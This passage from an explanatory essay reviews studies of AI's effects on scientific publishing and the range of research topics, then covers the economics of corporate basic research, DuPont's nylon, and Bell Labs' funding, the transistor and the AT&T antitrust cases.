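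Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex prose is no longer a reliable rough guide to quality for editors. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. This doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average, but when anyone can produce sophisticated prose, reviewers have to read further to tell a weak paper from a strong one.

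### A narrower range of topics

Scientists have also used AI as a research method since long before ChatGPT, for example to classify images or predict the properties of molecules. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this use in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They used a language model to identify the papers that used AI, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample. It found about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75 percent. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

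The first two figures almost certainly exaggerate how much AI helped these scientists. Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have published a paper that used AI, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. If 0.75 percent of papers were randomly labeled as using AI, someone with 4 papers would have a 3 percent chance of counting as an AI user, and someone with 40 papers would have a 26 percent chance. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation.

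Their other main finding is that AI-based research covers a narrower range of topics. They placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how widely batches of papers were spread. Papers that used AI covered 4.63 percent less of the space than other papers, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70 percent of the 200-plus subfields. Papers that cited the same AI-based work were also 22 percent less likely to cite each other. The best explanation the team found was that AI works where data is plentiful, so researchers with AI tools concentrate on the same well-documented problems.

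A gap of 4.63 percent is small, and part of it may come from vocabulary, since abstracts that mention neural networks will look somewhat alike whatever their topic. The gap is also a comparison between two groups of papers, and because fewer than 1 percent of papers involve AI, it can't show that science as a whole has become narrower.

The result may not carry over to language models either. Most of the papers used older methods that need large datasets, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot a question. *This Time Is Different* (2026), a study of 4.8 million publications, found that generative AI has spread more evenly across fields than earlier kinds of AI. But Hao and colleagues' early results for generative AI point the same way as their older ones, and some scientists told Codreanu's team that AI steered them toward safer projects.

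### The withdrawn study of a materials laboratory

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper that seemed to directly measure AI's effect on discoveries inside a company, which none of these other studies do. It described a US company with over 1,000 researchers, where some teams had started using an AI tool to find new materials. Those teams supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations than teams without the tool, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. The paper also reported that the researchers enjoyed their work less.

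The figures spread quickly while the paper was still a preprint under submission to the Quarterly Journal of Economics. The Wall Street Journal and The Economist cited them, two of MIT's leading economists praised the work, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

After people raised concerns about the paper's integrity, MIT reviewed it internally and announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research". MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) says the university asked arXiv to withdraw the paper and contacted the journal. arXiv removed it, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements, according to an editor's note to The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025). MIT kept the review confidential, so outsiders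 don't know exactly what it found.

The withdrawal removes one piece of evidence but leaves open whether AI helps in company laboratories. Studies of preprints and journal articles can't answer that question, because companies publish only part of their research and often keep failures secret. A company could provide much better evidence by giving an AI tool to randomly chosen teams and letting outsiders check its records. Even then, one firm's results might not apply to others, and a count of new materials would be a poor measure of how many were useful, as the dispute over GNoME showed.

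### Could AI slow science down?

In *Could AI slow science?*, published in July 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI could make individual scientists more productive but slow science as a whole. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the available measures progress stayed constant or slowed. They cite Bloom and colleagues' figures on research productivity, a fall in the share of "disruptive" papers, and the age of the discoveries that win Nobel Prizes. In 1970, 90 percent of the prizewinning discoveries had appeared in the previous 20 years, but by 2015 only 50 percent had.

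Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the growth in papers is one cause of the slowdown. Scientists can read only so much, and in a crowded field they rely on papers that are already famous, so they easily miss unfamiliar ideas. Universities also reward publication counts, so a researcher does better with several safe papers than with a risky project that might yield one paper after years of work. If AI makes papers easier to write, it strengthens both effects. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

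They think AI could do harm even if something else caused the slowdown. Many scientists are poor programmers, and peer reviewers seldom check code. Even before generative AI, misuse of machine learning had led to errors in over 600 papers across 30 fields. Of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none produced a clinically useful tool. Accurate predictions can also lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe kept adding small circles to the planets' paths to make their predictions fit observations.

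Their final concern is understanding. In the twentieth century the mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that others left the field, although many interesting questions remained. His proofs were hard to follow, and there was little credit left to win. AI could have the same effect on many fields at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of a slowdown is open to dispute. The disruption measure counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Changes in citation habits can therefore lower the score, and the measure rates the AlphaFold paper as not disruptive. The Nobel figures are ambiguous too, because the number of prizes is limited and the wait between a discovery and its prize would grow if major discoveries arrived faster than the committee could reward them. Narayanan and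 Kapoor concede that each measure has flaws but think that together they point to a slowdown. They also say that progress has clearly declined relative to the resources spent, while the trend in total progress is less certain. This concession matters because a falling return on each paper doesn't show that extra papers do any harm.

Some evidence also goes against Narayanan and Kapoor's fear that AI will concentrate attention on famous work, though the effects are small. In February 2023 Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues compared visitors who reached arXiv through Bing with those who came through Google, and found that Bing's users began opening more books, more recent papers and papers with fewer citations. Researchers who wrote papers with AI assistance also cited slightly less famous work than before.

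A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay discusses the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts it criticizes concern much more capable future systems. Such systems have since arrived in mathematics. The 32 famous problems solved in six months of 2026 are progress by nearly any definition, so "more papers, no more progress" no longer describes that field. The worry about understanding is probably more serious now, because people have to absorb in months what would once have taken decades.

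The argument is stronger in fields where checking is slow. AI has so far made papers in those fields easier to write without making experiments much faster, and some of the new papers are careless. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one made-up reference for every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one for every 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

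## Why would a company pay for basic science?

Private companies did much of the AI research described so far, and they gave some of the results away, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold2's predictions. Companies have paid for science for more than a century. In 2017, American businesses funded about $85 billion of basic and applied research, or 43 percent of the country's total, according to *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020). Yet standard economic theory predicts that companies will spend too little on research, especially basic research.

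### The case that companies will pay too little

The theory goes back to two economists who worked with the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that basic research is often useful in fields far from its own, so the company that pays for it can seldom use most of the results. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described research as the production of information and explained why information is hard to produce for profit.

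One difficulty is risk. Nobody can predict what an experiment will find, and no insurer would cover a failed project, because an insured team would have less reason to succeed. A large company can partly solve this by running many projects, each small compared with its income, so that the successes pay for the failures.

Spillovers are harder to deal with. A company that uses an idea usually reveals part of it, and employees take ideas with them when they change jobs. Selling an idea is also difficult, because buyers can't judge what it is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Patents help, but they cover only some uses. A company that discovers that a metal resists heat may be able to charge for products that rely on this property, but it can hardly charge another inventor who hears the news and decides to test similar metals. The problem is most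 severe for basic research, because its results are mostly useful for further research.

Stronger patents would let companies keep more of the gains from a discovery, but fewer people would then use it, even though sharing it costs almost nothing. Nelson held this view in 1959, when he assumed that nobody could patent a basic scientific finding. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) concedes that he was wrong about the law but still argues that such patents slow progress. A field advances fastest when many people try different approaches, and a patent on the underlying science lets one owner decide who may try.

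A project can be worth funding for society but not for a company. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 10 percent chance of success. Success would be worth $300 million to society as a whole, and the company could keep a quarter of that.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a success | $300 million | $75 million |
| Average value, counting failures | $30 million | $7.5 million |
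| The same, if the benefits come ten years later | $11.6 million | $2.9 million |
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million |

The third row discounts future money at 10 percent a year. To break even, the company would have to keep a third of the benefits without the delay and 86 percent with it, and few companies keep close to 86 percent. Running fifty such projects would make results steadier, but the company would still lose money on average.

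Real research managers don't have these numbers. Nelson came to think that economists, himself included, had made the uncertainty look more orderly than it was. In many of the projects he and others studied, the researchers had not imagined the path their work would take, so they could not have given it a probability.

### Private and social returns

The private return on research is the gain to whoever pays for it, and the social return is the gain to everyone. The difference is hard to measure because a company's R&D helps other companies by giving them ideas but hurts them by taking their customers. Taking customers is profitable for the company but adds nothing for society, so if this effect were larger, companies might be spending too much on R&D.

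Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the ways one company's research can help and hurt another. They rated pairs of American companies by how similar their patents were and by how much their markets overlapped. A maker of surgical lasers and a maker of laser printers might have similar patents but no customers in common, so each should gain from the other's research. If two companies sell printers based on different technologies, each one's research should mostly hurt the other.

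A promising new field can raise every company's R&D and profits at once, which would look like a spillover. To rule this out, the study used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make R&D cheaper for some companies without making their fields more promising. It found that the benefit from shared ideas was much larger than the harm from lost customers, and that social returns were at least twice private returns.

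Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 companies instead of 705 and extended it to 2015. They estimate that an extra $100 of R&D brings the company about $14 a year (a private return of 14 percent) and society about $58 (a social return of 58 percent). The ratio of social to private returns rose from about 3 to about 4 over the period.

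A method that compares pairs of companies can miss benefits that arrive decades later or in a distant industry, and basic research has many of these. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid the problem by looking at the whole economy. They imagine that all R&D stops for one year and then resumes with exactly the same projects. The country saves a year's research spending but reaches every later level of productivity a year late. The benefit per dollar of R&D is therefore

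(g ÷ r) ÷ (x ÷ y)

where g is the growth rate of income per person, r is the discount rate and x ÷ y is the share of national income that goes to R&D. With growth of 1.8 percent, an R&D share of 2.7 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, each dollar returns about $13. The corresponding rate of return is 67 percent a year.

This calculation automatically includes failed projects, duplicated work and the long-delayed effects of basic research. But it overstates the return by counting all growth as a result of R&D, when some comes from new businesses or from workers getting better at their jobs, and by leaving out the time and investment needed to put discoveries to use. It also leaves out longer lives, benefits to other countries and product improvements missing from the statistics, all of which would raise the estimate. Jones and Summers conclude that the return is high even after corrections.

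The $13 is also an average over all research, and the next dollar probably returns less. In the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 2.5, an advance today makes later ones harder to find, so part of its benefit fades. An extra dollar would then return about $7, which is still a very good investment for a country.

All these estimates are for R&D as a whole, most of which is development. Arrow's argument implies a wider gap for basic research, but none of these studies measures it directly.

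### When research pays anyway

Some companies profit from basic science. Zvi Griliches studied about 1,000 large American manufacturers between 1957 and 1977, and found that those that spent a larger share of their R&D on basic research were substantially more productive. But successful companies can more easily afford basic research, so it may not have caused all of the difference.

Nelson pointed out in 1959 that a company with many products has more chances to use an unexpected result. If the company in the example sold products in enough industries to keep half of the benefits instead of a quarter, the project would be worth $15 million to it on average, and it would fund the project unless it had to wait ten years for the benefits.

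A company can also profit from research by being first, especially when few others are interested in the field. Xerox began selling copiers based on xerography in 1950, 13 years after Chester Carlson invented the process. So few other companies were interested that Xerox could patent a range of related techniques. By contrast, when two IBM researchers announced a new class of superconductors in the 1980s, other laboratories made important further discoveries within weeks. Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher whom Arora and colleagues quote, pointed out that IBM would have had to share any profits with the owners of the patents on those later discoveries.

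A monopolist loses less to imitators, but Arrow showed that it can also have less reason to invent. Suppose customers would take 100 units of a product if it were free, and one fewer for each dollar of its price, and that an invention lowers the cost of a unit from $60 to $50. A monopolist's profit rises from $400 to $625, a gain of $225. If many competing companies make the product instead, they sell a total of 40 units at $60, and an inventor can charge them a royalty of $10 a unit and earn $400. The monopolist gains less because it was already making a profit without the invention.

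Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. If a rival might invent first, it could undercut the monopolist and take all its sales. The monopolist then has $625 at stake instead of $225, which gives it a stronger reason to invent than anyone else has.

In the 1890s, General Electric's (GE's) hold on electric lighting depended on Thomas Edison's carbon-filament bulb, according to Arora and colleagues' history of American innovation. GE's rival Westinghouse threatened that hold by buying the rights to a lamp that was 50 percent more efficient, invented by the German chemist Walther Nernst. In 1900 GE's managers approved a proposal from the engineer Charles Steinmetz for a research laboratory. William Coolidge developed longer-lasting tungsten filaments there, and Irving Langmuir found that filling the bulb with an inert gas reduced blackening. Langmuir's bulb became the industry standard,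 and he won the 1932 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work at the laboratory.

The idea of such a laboratory was fairly new. In 1885 the head of American Bell Telephone's patent department was convinced that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". Large companies at the time bought inventions from outsiders and employed scientists mainly to test materials and evaluate inventions they might buy.

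### Research as a way to learn from others

Buying inventions works only if the buyer understands them. In the 1910s the chemical company DuPont repeatedly tried to make viscose rayon, an artificial silk, from British patents. It failed because nobody there had the scientific knowledge to use them, and it eventually needed a joint venture with a European manufacturer that did.

In work published from 1989 onward, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term "absorptive capacity" for the ability to recognize, understand and apply useful outside knowledge. In their account, a company's R&D produces inventions and also keeps its staff able to learn from other people's. Nathan Rosenberg argued similarly in 1990 that a company might do basic research even if that research never led to a valuable discovery, because its scientists could then make use of what universities discovered.

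This explanation reverses part of the classic argument. Arrow expected spillovers to discourage research, because a company can't stop others from using what it discovers. But if only companies that do research can benefit from spillovers, a company should spend more on its own research when there is more to learn from outside.

The early history doesn't fit this prediction very well. In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues collected data on individual American companies from the 1920s and 1930s. The companies most likely to invest in research worked near the scientific frontier in fields where American universities were weak, such as electronics, physics and polymer chemistry, especially if they were large and had few competitors. American universities had started far behind. By 1897, Americans had earned only 73 doctorates in physics and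 101 in chemistry. If companies had mainly wanted to absorb university science, they should have done the most research where universities had the most to offer. They seem to have done research because they needed the knowledge and nobody nearby was producing it.

But European universities were much stronger, and American companies had plenty to learn from them, as GE had found with Nernst's lamp. Absorptive capacity may therefore have been one of several reasons for the first laboratories, though the finding counts against it as the main one.

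More recent evidence supports this. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that new scientific knowledge from universities and public institutes had little or no effect by itself on companies' R&D. Companies did benefit from hiring university-trained scientists, but they did less research of their own when universities produced finished inventions.

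### DuPont and nylon

DuPont had relied on other people's science for rayon. In 1927 it started a program of basic research, and one of its managers, Charles Stine, toured universities looking for brilliant young chemists who were not yet famous. He hired Wallace Carothers from Harvard. DuPont could offer Carothers more research time and better equipment than a university could, including a device for removing water from chemical reactions that proved essential for making very large molecules.

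Carothers worked on polymers, the class of materials that includes rubber and silk. Chemists were still arguing about what polymers were, according to EBSCO's *Carothers Invents Nylon*. Some thought they were clusters of small molecules held together by an unknown force. Others, including Carothers, thought they were single, very long molecules with ordinary chemical bonds. In a letter to DuPont that appears in Caveman Chemistry's *Chapter 28. DuPont (Plastics)*, he proposed to settle the matter by building molecules of 300 or 400 carbon atoms, one simple reaction at a time, though he admitted the idea was "a little fantastic".

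The method worked, and it also showed DuPont how to make fibers. Time's *$5 Billion Investment in Abundance* reports that nylon reached mass production in 1939, after five years and $27 million of applied research. DuPont could pay for that research and had little competition, so it made a great deal of money from nylon. DuPont may have been lucky that the answer to a scientific dispute could also be used to make stockings, but Stine had chosen a field in which the company already sold products.

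Nelson thinks this kind of research is common. In 1959 he still half believed that basic researchers take no interest in practical uses, but he changed his mind after studying the transistor, which came from Bell Labs. Much basic research starts from a practical puzzle, such as why a device works differently than theory predicts. A company that chooses such puzzles from its own business can expect to use more of the answers than the classic argument suggests.

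DuPont still couldn't keep all the benefits of its research. Carothers published his results, and European chemists quickly used them to develop other synthetic fibers. Two British chemists made a polyester that DuPont had missed, and DuPont had to buy the American rights to a product based partly on its own research.

### Own use and rivals' use

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer studied this trade-off in a 2021 paper in the American Economic Review. In their model, a company's research lowers the cost of developing both its own inventions and its rivals', and the rivals' inventions reduce its profits. Suppose a $10 million project would save a company $12 million on its own inventions. The company should go ahead unless rivals would use the results to take more than $2 million of its profits. Benefits to companies in other industries don't affect the decision, since they don't reduce the company's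 profits.

To test the model, the team tracked who used each company's science. Patents cite the scientific papers they draw on, so the team matched these citations to about 800,000 papers by scientists at American companies between 1980 and 2015. The sample covers 3,807 publicly traded manufacturers. If a company's own patents cited its papers, the team counted this as internal use. If another company's patents cited them, the team weighted the citation by how much the two companies' products overlapped. In an earlier survey, laboratory directors at companies whose patents cited more corporate science also reported that other firms' research mattered more to their projects, which supports the method.

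A company's scientific papers added more to its stock market value if its own patents used them, and less if rivals' patents did. Companies also went on to publish more after using their own papers, and less after rivals used them. But papers that are useful to the company tend to be useful to others too. Papers cited by a company's own patents received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for papers its patents didn't cite, so a company can't easily choose research that only it will use.

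Arora and colleagues don't claim that these relationships are causal. Growing interest in a field might increase both a company's research and its rivals' citations, which would hide some of the harm from rivals' use. When they used tax credits to isolate changes in rivals' patenting, the estimated harm was larger. They also found that companies did less follow-up research after patent protection weakened for the inventions based on it, as the model predicts.

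In 1990, patents were as likely to cite their own company's science as a rival's, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite a rival's, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). Between 1985 and 2015, rivals' use of a company's science grew by about 350 percent, while the company's own use grew by about 150 percent. Over roughly the same period, the number of papers that companies published per dollar of sales fell by about 60 percent.

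In the 2020 version of the study, the team estimates that the shift could explain up to 40 percent of the fall in publications, which is probably too high. They estimate that a 1 percent rise in rivals' use lowers publications by 0.146 percent. To estimate the effect of a 350 percent rise, they multiply this figure by 350, a shortcut that is accurate only for small changes. In their equation the effect compounds, so that rise lowers publications by about 20 percent. The growth in internal use raises them by about 8 percent, leaving a net fall of about 13 percent. Rivals' growing use of corporate science would then explain roughly a fifth of the decline.

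## What made Bell Labs productive, and who benefited?

Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs) had less reason than most corporate laboratories to worry about rivals using its science. It belonged to AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly until 1984. Telephone customers paid for the research whether or not AT&T could sell the results. Bell Labs scientists invented the transistor and the solar cell, and work done there has won nine Nobel Prizes. Many of the benefits went to other companies, partly because the government sued AT&T twice.

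### How telephone customers paid for research

AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone companies, the long-distance network, and Western Electric, which made nearly all the equipment the telephone companies bought. Together they formed the Bell System. AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned Bell Labs. Each local company paid AT&T a small percentage of its revenue under what AT&T called a license contract, and about half of that money went to the Labs.

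The Labs' budget in 1975 was $656.5 million, almost as much as the National Science Foundation's, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit* (1976). Western Electric provided 49 percent, for developing particular products. AT&T provided 34 percent, which covered all of the research and the earliest stage of development. Most of the rest came directly from the operating companies and from the government. Bruce Hannay, the Labs' vice-president for research, explained that Western Electric didn't pay for basic research because nobody could have decided how much of the cost of that research belonged in the price of any particular piece of equipment.

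Regulators set telephone prices so that AT&T could cover its approved costs and earn a fixed return on its capital. Research was one of those costs, and MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead Long Live Bell Labs* describes the result as a "research tax" on every phone call. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) points out that AT&T therefore had little incentive to cut research. Any savings would eventually have gone to customers as lower prices.

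Telephone customers paid little for Bell Labs' basic research. The Bell System spent 2 to 3 percent of its revenue on R&D between 1966 and 1982. About a tenth of the Labs' budget went to basic research, according to a 1989 Fortune article quoted in Watzinger and Schnitzer's *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022). If that share was typical, basic research cost customers about a quarter of a cent for every dollar they paid the telephone company.

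Most of the staff worked on development. In the early 1960s the Labs employed about 11,000 people, of whom only about 500 were research scientists and engineers. The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary R&D Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026) puts the staff at about 25,000 by the early 1980s, when the budget had reached $2 billion a year.

This arrangement avoided the problem Arrow and Nelson had described, because AT&T recovered the cost of research from phone bills even when the benefits went mostly to others. But customers had no say in this and no way to tell whether they were getting their money's worth.

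### The transistor

The telephone network needed amplifiers because signals fade with distance, and it needed switches to connect callers. Its amplifiers were vacuum tubes, which were bulky, used a lot of power and often burned out. They also worked poorly at the high frequencies that interested communications researchers by the 1930s. The encyclopedia article *Bell Labs* describes the exchanges of the time as electromechanical. They used relays, whose moving metal contacts are slow and wear out. A solid device that could amplify a current could also switch it, so it might eventually replace both tubes and relays.

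In *The Link Between Science and Invention*, Nelson (1962) traced how the Labs arrived at such a device. Physicists had known since about 1900 that semiconductors such as germanium conduct electricity less well than metals, and sometimes pass it more easily in one direction than the other. A quantum-mechanical model published in 1931 explained most of this behavior. A semiconductor contains two kinds of charge carrier: electrons, which are negative, and "holes", places where an electron is missing, which behave like positive charges. Traces of other elements determine which kind is in the majority. During the Second World War, researchers at Bell Labs and Purdue University learned to make very pure crystals for radar and to add those traces precisely. But almost everyone ignored the minority carriers in each crystal.

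In 1945 William Shockley, a physicist at Bell Labs, persuaded its managers to combine research on solids in one group. The group had about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, probably fewer than half of whom worked on semiconductors. Its early reports gave its purpose as advancing knowledge of semiconductors and mentioned devices only as examples of what might follow. Shockley badly wanted to build an amplifier, but several of his colleagues had little interest in practical uses.

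William Shockley's first design for a semiconductor amplifier failed. He expected an external electric field to change the number of electrons free to carry current through the semiconductor. The measured effect was about a thousandth of what he had predicted and sometimes went in the wrong direction. John Bardeen proposed that the electrons were trapped at the surface. In late 1947, during experiments prompted by this idea, he and Walter Brattain placed two contacts close together on a germanium crystal. Connecting a battery to one contact increased the current through the other. They had made an amplifier, but it worked on a different principle from the one they had in mind.

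The most obvious explanation was that holes were flowing through a crystal in which electrons were the majority. Once Shockley realized that minority carriers mattered, he designed a better device on paper, the junction transistor, made of three layers of semiconductor. It needed purer and more orderly crystals than the first transistor. Gordon Teal and J. B. Little developed a way to pull a single crystal out of molten germanium, and W. G. Pfann invented zone refining, in which a narrow molten zone moves along a bar and sweeps impurities to one end. The Labs had a reliable junction transistor by 1951.

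By Nelson's figures, the two years of semiconductor research before the transistor's discovery cost less than about half a million dollars, excluding the metallurgists' work and all work before 1946. Turning the discovery into a product cost more. Early transistors were handmade, and their performance could change if someone slammed a door. The Labs set up a separate development group in 1948, and by 1950 more people were working on development than on research.

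### Freedom and its limits

James Fisk, the Labs' president when Nelson wrote, saw "no difference between good science and good science relevant to our business". The Labs made this roughly true by choosing whom to hire, employing no geneticists and few organic chemists. Scientists at the Labs could mostly pick their own problems, and could drop them to help a colleague with something more interesting.

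Nelson thought this freedom suited basic research because good scientists often can't explain in advance why an approach seems promising. A manager who insisted on a clear justification would have turned down some of the best projects. Freedom also helped the Labs recruit scientists who would have refused to work in any other company laboratory, even though the salaries were not especially high for industry. Research and development shared a building, which kept the researchers aware of what telephone engineers needed.

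Sometimes a telephone problem led to science with no use in telephones. In the early 1930s Karl Jansky was looking for the sources of static on radio telephone links and found that some of it came from the Milky Way. His discovery began radio astronomy, but the Labs eventually asked him to change research topics. Three decades later Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, also at Bell Labs, found a faint radio noise that they couldn't get rid of. It was radiation left over from the early universe, and the discovery won them a Nobel Prize. By the 1970s the Labs supported astrophysics openly, partly for its possible use in long-distance communication and partly because it interested physicists, though they still refused to pay for experiments in high-energy physics.

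### Sharing the transistor

AT&T had a patent on the transistor, one of the century's most valuable inventions, and licensed it to almost anyone who asked. According to *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021), more than 100 people from about 40 companies spent nine days in April 1952 learning how transistors worked and how to make them. Over 30 companies then bought licenses for a $25,000 advance on royalties.

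Sony, then a small, struggling company, licensed the transistor in 1953 and by 1957 had a pocket radio that went on to sell more than 1.5 million units. Texas Instruments hired Teal away from the Labs to help it mass-produce transistors. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, learned about transistors at one of Bell's courses.

AT&T had two reasons to keep royalties low. The government had filed an antitrust suit in 1949, and high royalties would have drawn attention to the company's market power. Some of its engineers also expected AT&T to benefit from improvements made elsewhere. The company could welcome those improvements because it was a huge user of electronics and had little competition in telephones. Arora and colleagues found the opposite attitude in later companies, which feared their rivals.

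Patents that built on the transistor increased sharply after 1952. AT&T at first charged a royalty of 5 percent of a transistor's selling price, then lowered it to 2 percent in 1953. These patents increased little further after the settlement of the antitrust suit ended the royalties in 1956, so access and training probably mattered more than price. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because no other invention was similar enough to the transistor to serve as a comparison.

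### The 1956 settlement

The 1949 suit sought to separate Western Electric from AT&T, which the government accused of shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the split. In January 1956 the two sides agreed to a consent decree, a settlement enforced by a court. It barred AT&T from nearly every business except telecommunications and required the company to license its existing patents free of charge. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3 percent of all US patents then in force.

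To see how other inventors used Bell's patents, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited them. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others, matched by year, technology class and number of citations received before the suit. The two groups were cited at nearly the same rate from 1949 to 1954. The Bell patents began to receive more citations in 1955, when companies could already have known that free licensing was coming.

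Between 1955 and 1960, the average Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17 percent more than the 0.115 expected without the decree. Small companies and individual inventors who were new to patenting increased their citations by 32 percent, while all others increased theirs by about 6 percent. Before the decree, small firms had found it harder to get a license because AT&T preferred to license its patents to companies that had patents to offer in return.

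A few large companies, including General Electric and Westinghouse, already shared patents with AT&T, so the decree gave them nothing new. They didn't start citing Bell patents more often, which makes it less likely that Bell's fields had simply become more promising. The citations could still overstate the increase in invention, since a company with a free license no longer has a reason to avoid citing a Bell patent. But the total number of patents also grew by about 25 percent in narrow fields where Bell had patents, compared with similar fields where it had none. That growth began in 1953, so the decree can't explain all of it, and the transistor licenses may explain some.

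Almost none of the extra invention was in telecommunications, the industry the suit targeted. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) report the same result in the published version of the study. A manufacturer could now use AT&T's telephone patents for free but had hardly anyone to sell telephones to, because the operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other companies' phones.

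AT&T kept doing research after it had to give away its patents. It built on its own patents somewhat less than before, but the decline was less than a third of the increase among other companies. The Labs' staff grew from about 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, and their patents shifted toward telecommunications. This is what one would expect from a company whose customers paid for its research through their phone bills. A drug company forced to give away its patents would probably react very differently.

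### The 1984 breakup

The government sued again in 1974, with much the same complaint, and this time it won a breakup. Under an agreement announced in January 1982 and carried out in 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional ones. It kept Western Electric, the long-distance business and most of Bell Labs. The regional companies could buy equipment from anyone, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

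In this second experiment, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies instead of individual patents. They counted a narrow technology as affected if the Bell System had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. The comparison group was other technologies in the same branch of the Patent Office's classification. Patenting in the two groups followed the same trend from 1970 until the announcement, then diverged.

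For AT&T's own patents, the study needed a different comparison because there was only one Bell System. It used a weighted mix of other companies (49 percent IBM, 40 percent Kodak and 11 percent General Electric) whose combined patenting had matched Bell's before 1982. For Bell's high-impact patents, defined as the 10 percent of patents in each field and year that later patents cited most, the study used a different mix, mostly General Motors, DuPont and Kodak.

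| Patents filed, 1982 to 1990 | Estimated effect of the breakup |
|---|---|
| All US inventors, in Bell's fields | up 19% (likely range 7% to 31%) |
| The same, leaving out Bell | up 21% |
| Bell and its successor companies | down 24% |
| High-impact patents of Bell and its successors | up 37% |

The first row amounts to about 1,065 extra patents a year, roughly ten times the number that Bell's successors stopped filing. Unlike in 1956, established companies did much of the inventing. About half the increase came from firms that had already patented in the same branch of technology, presumably because they had been waiting for a customer. Other telecommunications companies also raised their research spending from about 4 to 6 percent of sales in 1983, so they weren't just patenting more of what they already did.

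Part of the 19 percent may reflect inventors leaving the comparison technologies for the new market. The estimate for Bell's own patents depends heavily on IBM. The government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the same day it announced the AT&T settlement, and if IBM then began to patent more freely, the estimate overstates Bell's decline. The same study also found that patenting in oil technologies rose by about 15 percent relative to similar fields after the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil, which supports the main result.

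The data also end in 1990, and patents are a poor measure of basic science. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that work done at the Labs between 1982 and 1990 won four Nobel Prizes. But a laboratory can keep producing good work for years with people and projects from better-funded times, so the prizes don't show that basic research there was safe without a guaranteed income.

### Inventions that had to wait

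Other companies invented much more once they could sell to telephone companies, so the monopoly had probably been holding some inventions back. AT&T also held back some of its own. Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that customers would use the telephone less if they might be recorded. A company with competitors would have had to worry that one of them would sell the machine first.

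The cellular telephone is a less clear case. Engineers at the Labs outlined a cellular network in the late 1940s, but testing in Chicago began only in the late 1970s, according to the Wall Street Journal article. The article praises the lack of competition for giving engineers decades to work out difficult ideas. Customers might have preferred to have the technology sooner, but it was very hard to build, and regulators also caused long delays.

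In the 1930s, federal investigators found that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used fewer than half of them. A laboratory with broad interests will naturally patent things its owner doesn't need, so this proves less than it seems to. Still, other companies couldn't use those patents without a license until they expired, 17 years after issue. Five years after AT&T's breakup, the Labs' president, Ian Ross, said they were turning ideas into products about 30 percent faster.

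### Explaining the Labs' success

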